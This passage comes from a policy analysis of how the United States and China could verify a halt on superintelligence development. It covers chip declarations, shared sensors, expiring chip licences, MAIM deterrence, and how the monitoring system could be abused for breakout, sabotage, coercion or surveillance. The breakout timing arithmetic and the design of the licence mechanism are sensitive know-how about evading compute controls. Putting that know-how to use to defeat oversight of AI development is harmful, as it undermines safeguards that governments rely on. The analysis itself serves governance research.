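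None of these arrangements turned one country's export controls into a system that the country targeted by them could use to check the country imposing them. The closest practical approach is probably to follow the CoCom model with suppliers and the START model with China, and to create a central agency only after the United States and China have some experience checking each other.

### Recording American chips and exchanging declarations

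The United States could start by recording the AI chips in its own data centres, without asking China for anything. BIS's main law covers exports and later transfers abroad, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law to cover chips at home. The Commerce Department's abandoned reporting proposal of September 2024 is a useful starting point, though its reporting threshold of about 50,000 H100s would have to be far lower.

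Every quarter without a record adds to the number of chips that officials would later have to trace from old invoices. Members of Congress who would never vote for a treaty register might still support a domestic record to stop smuggling, since some Chinese-owned companies in the United States have passed chips on to Southeast Asia.

The two governments could then exchange declarations, beginning with the locations and capacities of their largest data centres and later adding chip serial numbers. To avoid handing over a complete list of targets, each could give the other only a digital fingerprint of every entry, computed from the entry and a random number so that nobody could guess the contents. It would reveal single entries when inspectors asked for them. If it had changed an entry, the fingerprint would no longer match.

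Inspectors could test a declaration against manufacturers' records. Suppose Nvidia's records show 10 million chips in the United States and the American declaration leaves out 1% of them. If Chinese inspectors choose 300 serial numbers at random from Nvidia's records and ask to see the chips, the chance that at least one is undeclared is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

But 1% of 10 million is 100,000 chips. To have the same chance of noticing 1,000 missing chips, inspectors would have to check about 30,000 serial numbers. A missing chip might be broken or lost, so it would be a reason to ask questions rather than proof of cheating. American inspectors would need the same access to Huawei's records, and both sides would have to compare sales with factory output in case a manufacturer had deleted some sales from its records.

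China's declaration would have to include smuggled Nvidia chips, and BIS could use their serial numbers to trace the people who sold them. Chinese owners would have good reason to hide these chips unless the US government promised not to use the declarations for prosecutions or new restrictions. An amnesty for chips bought before a fixed date might be enough, though American prosecutors would dislike it.

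### Building and testing equipment together

American and Chinese engineers would next have to design verification equipment that both governments could inspect. Existing export law would make this harder. Under the "deemed exports" rule, which Scher and colleagues describe, an American needs a BIS licence to share controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the United States. An American engineer who showed a Chinese colleague how a secure chip worked might therefore be breaking the law. BIS would have to authorise the project and decide in advance which designs the engineers could discuss.

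According to Rehman, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department two years to assess better security mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, American companies might still be working on these mechanisms in late 2030. If Chinese engineers see the designs only then, they will have to accept or reject a finished American product. It would be better to involve them while the designs can still change, at least for equipment that sits outside the chip and reveals few American secrets.

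Power sensors and network equipment are the easiest place to begin. One government could supply 100 identical sensors, and the other could choose 20 at random to take apart before installing the rest. If ten of the 100 had been altered, the second government would have about a 90% chance of opening at least one of them. This works only if the alteration is visible when the sensor is taken apart, so simple devices with few components are safer than complicated ones.

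A trial at a few sites could follow. Each government might choose one commercial data centre that runs existing models and let the other install sensors there. The host would occasionally start a small training run in secret, and the visitors would try to detect it. Both sides would learn how much commercial information the sensors reveal and how many false alarms a whole building produces, which they cannot learn from experiments on one or a few chips. A data centre in a third country might be less sensitive than one in Virginia or Inner Mongolia.

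The two governments would learn little about secret data centres from even a very successful trial, and would still have to look for them by other means.

### Sharing the power to act

The hardest step for the United States is giving up the right to decide alone. Until it does, it could stop the whole process and still control its chips. Under a treaty like MIRI's, it would normally have to approve chip sales to monitored Chinese data centres and close American data centres that broke the treaty's limits.

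Each country would also want protection in case the other left. Scher and colleagues mention three possibilities that their draft does not include:

- American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's chips.
- Manufacturers could build new chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their approval.
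- The two countries could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if one of the two withdrew.

The switches would be the most direct protection, but also the most dangerous option if a government used them in an unrelated conflict. They would at least give both governments the same power, unlike export chips that only Washington could disable. Placing the computers in third countries might be more acceptable to both sides, but either government would hesitate to put its most valuable computers where it could not defend them.

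A weakness of this order is that China would reveal a good deal in the early steps while American chip controls continued. Washington could offer something in return at each stage, such as approving advanced chips for a Chinese data centre that accepted American sensors, a small version of O'Keefe's bargain. If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, no such offer could include Blackwell chips while the act's ban lasted.

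### Where the US-China talks stand

American and Chinese officials talk about AI, but the terms they have announced include very little verification. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI. The U.S. government made no similar statement at the time, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

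The United States and China held talks on AI in September, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. On 24 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

A day later the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would also share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*,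 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no such agreement, so the report is a weak basis for expecting binding limits.

BIS's new restrictions on chips and remote access took effect on the same date. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the restrictions to test the improvement in relations. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or export controls, and that early results in farm trade could build trust. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit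 in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

The incident channel belongs to the second of MIRI's stages, but neither government has announced the chip declarations that belong to the first. A channel is useful if an AI system causes an accident or one side mistakes a cyberattack for an act of war. It would give neither government evidence about the other's training runs.

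### What followed the July letter

Many people inside the AI companies want their governments to go further. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

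The letter asked for the option to slow down, which both a halt and a temporary slowdown would require. Its short text did not call for a ban or mention chips. Supporters of MIRI's draft and people who want to keep developing AI under better supervision could therefore both sign it.

The companies' response has been clearer than the government's. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government became involved. In September Amodei published his plan for pacing, and Anthropic began to publish measurements of how much AI contributes to its research. The measurements could help outside evaluators judge when a slowdown is needed, but a foreign government would still have to trust the company's figures.

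Washington and Beijing agreed to their dialogue two months after the letter, though there is no evidence that the letter prompted it. The agenda Bessent described, which includes testing methods and incident alerts, is narrower than what the employees requested. American officials could begin to close that gap by proposing joint work on sensors or data-centre declarations. Either would fit a dialogue about risk without requiring Washington to lift any chip controls first.

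## Turning a halt's monitoring to national or political advantage

To verify a ban on superintelligence, governments would gather AI chips in known buildings, admit inspectors and perhaps install switches that could turn the chips off. A government could use the same arrangements to develop AI faster than its rivals, attack their data centres, pressure other countries or control its own citizens.

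### Breaking out with chips already in place

A breakout is an attempt to build the forbidden system before others can stop it. MIRI's draft agreement leaves AI chips with their owners, so a government planning a breakout would already have its chips, and they would be in fewer, larger buildings than before.

At half their peak eight-bit rate, 100,000 H100s perform about 10²⁰ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take:

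10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days

| Size of run | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP, the draft's limit on further training | 17 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit on new models | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, about 25 times the DeepSeek-R1 run | 11.6 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 116 days | 11.6 days |

Real training runs lose time to faults. The government would also need data and code, though it could prepare those in secret. If inspectors had slowed the links between chips, engineers would first have to replace the network equipment, which might take longer than the run. Nobody knows whether 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough for superintelligence, and that would depend heavily on how much secret research the government had done beforehand.

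An open breakout would begin with the expulsion of inspectors, so other members would notice it immediately. They would then have days to choose between sanctions, which work slowly, and an attack on a country that might have nuclear weapons. A government could gain time by letting the inspectors stay and disputing what they had seen. The draft allows five days for an explanation and 24 hours for opening a site to a challenge inspection. Together, that is about half the time 100,000 H100s need to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

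The United States would enter a halt ahead of China. The five largest American owners of AI chips have more than five times as much computing power as China, according to estimates for the end of 2025. A halt that leaves chips in place would preserve that advantage, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably conclude that Washington can resume its lead at will.

### Why a government might ignore the exit rules

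A member may leave the agreement if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must ship its larger clusters and its chip-making equipment to places the Executive Council approves, or destroy them while inspectors watch. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues took the wording about supreme interests from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires only 90 days' notice. They found little precedent for the duty to remove equipment.

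These terms heavily penalise an honest exit. A government that wants superintelligence would do better to keep its chips and say nothing, since 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP during the notice period. It would risk sanctions or an attack, but it would face those risks anyway once it began training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the example of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite United Nations sanctions.

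The exit rules would still help the other members interpret what they saw. If a government announced its withdrawal and then refused to move its chips, its intentions would be clear to them.

Punishing the United States or China would be difficult, because the Executive Council acts by consensus and the draft does not appear to exclude an accused member from the vote. Enforcement would then fall to individual governments. Article XII lets them use cyberattacks or military strikes if they have credible evidence of a violation, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards.

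Either leading government could use this arrangement as a pretext for an attack. It could bomb a third country's data centre, claim to have secret evidence, and then block any finding that the attack was unjustified. The draft requires a public statement of the purpose and targets, and forbids annexation and regime change. These conditions would not stop a dishonest attacker, though they would embarrass it.

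### A register that doubles as a target list

A register shared between rivals would also show each where to attack the other. This would change little for the largest sites, because satellite images and company announcements already reveal many of them. But the register would add smaller sites, and its details of chips and connections would help a military planner work out which buildings mattered most for training.

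*Superintelligence Strategy* treats this kind of exposure as a source of stability. Hendrycks and colleagues expect any great power to try to disable a rival's AI project before the rival could gain sole control of superintelligence or lose control of it. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A threatened government would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. If all governments knew this sequence in advance, they could back down at an early step. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks.

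Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a government under MAIM threatens to disable an AI project before it succeeds, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. AI projects therefore have to stay visible and vulnerable. MAIM also calls for inspections, so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs a chatbot, and for data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Scher and colleagues left remote siting out of their draft because many data centres are already near cities and, in their view, could probably be shut down without much harm to people nearby.

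MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that such threats are unlikely to work. A government has to know what would provoke an attack, and Hendrycks's main example, fully automated AI research, arrives gradually. The growth in Claude's share of Anthropic's research during 2026 shows how hard it would be to pick the day a rival should strike. Sabotage may also only delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected just 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, players representing the US and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the work and never stopped it.

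The demand for inspections also looks circular to MIRI, because a government is supposed to gain access by threatening sabotage, but without access it cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without exact limits. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also think automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. Even a threat that failed to stop a determined rival could force it to spend money protecting its data centres.

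That last reply partly answers an objection by Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND. They argue that a government threatened with an attack on its AI programme may as well continue, because it loses the programme whether it gives in or is attacked. But such a government might protect the programme well enough to survive an attack, and the threat would then have made the programme harder to stop.

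False alarms are another danger. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives an example in which American officials see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and start a round of sabotage. Each government might also strike early because it expects the other to.

Two more objections concern how long the standoff could last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that AI projects would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for a rival state to see into the projects and sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that threats of sabotage work only if the important decision-makers already believe in them, and that progress in hardware and algorithms would probably make the standoff temporary.

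A halt would remove some of these difficulties. MIRI prefers to set the limits earlier, at chip factories or at large concentrations of chips, where outsiders can see violations. Expelling inspectors or moving chips without permission is far easier to recognise than a gradual rise in automated research. But if the halt collapsed, each government would have a recent list of the other's sites and a strong reason to strike before the other finished a training run.

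Two of the RAND critics, Mueller and Mazarr, have also worked on alternatives that would make attacks less rewarding. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. One way to become more resilient is to spread computing over many sites, but MIRI's draft forbids governments from using more sites than inspectors can cover.

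### Switches and expiring licences

Remote shutdown would let a government stop a rival's chips without bombing them. A shutdown command has to reach the chip, however, and an owner who expects one can cut the connection. An expiring licence avoids this problem because the chip stops unless it receives permission to continue. The design with small security blocks spread across the chip, which Ansari credits to James Petrie, would work roughly as follows:

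1. The chip generates a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old licence.
2. The licensing authority signs a new licence for that number with its secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its permanent memory and adds to its usage allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works.
5. When it reaches zero, the blocks interrupt essential circuits.

In another version, a chip without a licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. This limit would ruin a cloud business but would be too weak to enforce a halt. Running at 1%, a cluster of 100,000 H100s does the work of 1,000 and still reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

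Whoever held the secret key could use it in disputes that had nothing to do with AI safety. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), where they argued that a state with authority over the central points of a global network can exploit it by watching what passes through and by cutting others off. Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgian-based system banks use to send each other payment messages. The US government used SWIFT records to trace terrorist funds, and SWIFT later disconnected Iranian banks under Western pressure.

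A chip-monitoring system would let an official with access to the register and the use reports see which countries were expanding their AI industries, and an official with the licensing key could stop that expansion. If Washington alone licensed Nvidia's chips, it could threaten to withhold licences from Brazil's data centres during a tariff dispute. Ansari calls such authority "a single point of geopolitical leverage" and thinks many states would reject it.

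MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if inspectors could not verify their use. The Council acts by consensus, so the United States and China, the two governments most capable of a breakout, could each block a shutdown of their own chips. They could still agree to shut down chips in countries with no vote, such as Brazil or France.

Sharing the key does not fully solve this. If every government in a group must sign each licence, any one of them can stop everyone's chips by refusing. If every government must agree to a shutdown, a cheating member can block the shutdown of its own chips. A majority rule reduces both problems. In a group of five, chips would stop only if three governments refused a licence, and a single cheating member could not block a shutdown. The Council has only two members, so it would need to grow before a majority differed from unanimity.

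A 30-day licence would let 100,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP after the last renewal, and even a one-day licence would allow more than eight times the computation of a banned run. With short licences, a broken connection or a diplomatic quarrel could also quickly cut off ordinary users, such as a hospital that relies on an AI system. An allowance measured in operations would suit a halt better than one measured in days, but inference uses up the same allowance. A data centre serving millions of people would need an allowance large enough for a banned run, so inspectors would still have to check what its chips were doing.

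### Secrets and commercial advantage

Inspectors who could confirm that a site was obeying the rules would also see how the site worked. AI Frontiers notes that watching a rival's progress and stealing its methods can be nearly the same activity. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

The draft contains several protections. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away from a training site. In a challenge inspection, both the host and the member that asked for it must approve the team. The team may report only what is relevant to the agreement. Staff examine training data under supervision, and the system logs their access.

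Other parts of the draft weaken these protections. Article X requires the Coalition Technical Body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If a French company applied to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, both governments would receive its training code, and they might also receive any copies of the model that the technical body requested during training. Under Article XIII, members will not get access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, which seems to conflict with Article X. A final treaty would have to specify which rule prevails.

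The French company would also depend on American and Chinese goodwill, since inspectors from either country could refuse to approve the run. An American inspector could delay a European medical model that competed with an American one and claim to be acting out of caution. The draft lets the technical body presume approval for safe uses such as medicine, but each Council member can veto that decision. A treaty could make this abuse harder by requiring inspectors to give reasons for each refusal and letting an independent panel hear appeals.

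### Control of researchers and citizens

A government could also use the system against its own people. The draft requires each member to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers whose work is close to forbidden topics and punishes those who break the rules. To help verify the ban, the coalition could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Article VIII forbids teaching, publishing or funding banned research as well as doing it.

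The number of people affected depends on where officials draw the boundary. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Millions, perhaps tens of millions, have basic technical knowledge of AI. A government that defined "near" broadly could justify watching a large part of its technical workforce. It could also prosecute a troublesome academic for banned research and keep the evidence secret on the grounds that publishing it would spread dangerous methods.

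The draft agreement offers asylum to people who report violations of it or other serious risks of human extinction. An official who revealed that the police were using the monitoring system to follow dissidents would apparently not qualify, because the agreement does not forbid that use. Banning it and protecting people who report abuse would be a simple improvement, though some governments would probably resist.

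Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse central control of AI infrastructure, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers, but argue that continuing without an agreement carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. They say a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and if the system obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give societies time to build institutions that could prevent this. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts some research.

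The comparison is persuasive for anyone who thinks superintelligence is close and its makers could control it, because permanent rule by a handful of people would be worse than intrusive inspections. But the argument leaves out options between a halt and an unregulated race, such as strict licensing of AI companies, which someone might prefer to both. It also offers little to people who already live under authoritarian governments. A halt would give those governments new legal reasons to watch scientists, and they could keep using existing AI models for surveillance. Since the halt might last for decades, each government would have to limit these powers from the start.

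### Which safeguards are ready

Some protections against abuse need technology that nobody has built, while others need only an agreement that governments are willing to keep. The technical ratings in the table come from Ansari (April 2026), except the one for supervised access.

| Safeguard | Technical state | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | The host continuing to admit inspectors |
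| Supervised and logged access to data | Ordinary computer security | Both sides trusting whoever keeps the logs |
| Expiring licences and remote shutdown | Need research and development | Who holds the keys |
| Joint keys | Speculative, with no prototype | Which governments sign, and what happens if one does not answer |
| Vetoes | Need no technology | Members using them in good faith |
| Expiry dates on powers | Need no technology | Governments letting the powers lapse |

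Inspectors and access logs are the realistic choice for an agreement in the next few years. Each government could keep its own copy of the log, so that neither could alter the record unnoticed. A log would help identify an inspector who had copied a file, but it would be no use against one who remembered a design.

Restricting access is the easiest way to limit espionage, because people can't leak information they haven't seen. A power sensor reveals less than a person reading training code, and a testing facility reveals less if it reports only whether a declaration was true instead of releasing the results. MIRI's rule that the two leading governments receive everything conflicts with this approach. Those governments could instead receive full records of each other's sites, which they need for verification, and only summaries of everyone else's unless a record showed signs of a violation.

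Joint keys would be the strongest protection against coercion by a single government, but they cannot be part of an early agreement because engineers have not yet built and tested them. Until then, leaving out remote switches would be safer. Inspectors can already cut a building's power by hand, and the host can see them do it. In a breakout the host would expel the inspectors first, so the other members would have to rely on sanctions or force.

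Vetoes protect the United States and China from each other and do little for other countries. Giving those countries votes would reduce the risk that the two powers use the system against them, but it would make the agreement slower to change and probably harder for Washington and Beijing to accept.

MIRI's draft has no expiry date. Its members would hold a review conference every three years, but only the Executive Council could amend the text. A fixed end date for the ban would be dangerous, because governments would prepare to race as the date approached. Expiry dates would make more sense for particular powers, such as tracking researchers' jobs, so that national legislatures had to renew them every few years. In the United States, a vote in Congress could expose abuses and end a power officials had misused. In China, where the Communist Party controls the legislature, renewal would probably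 be a formality.
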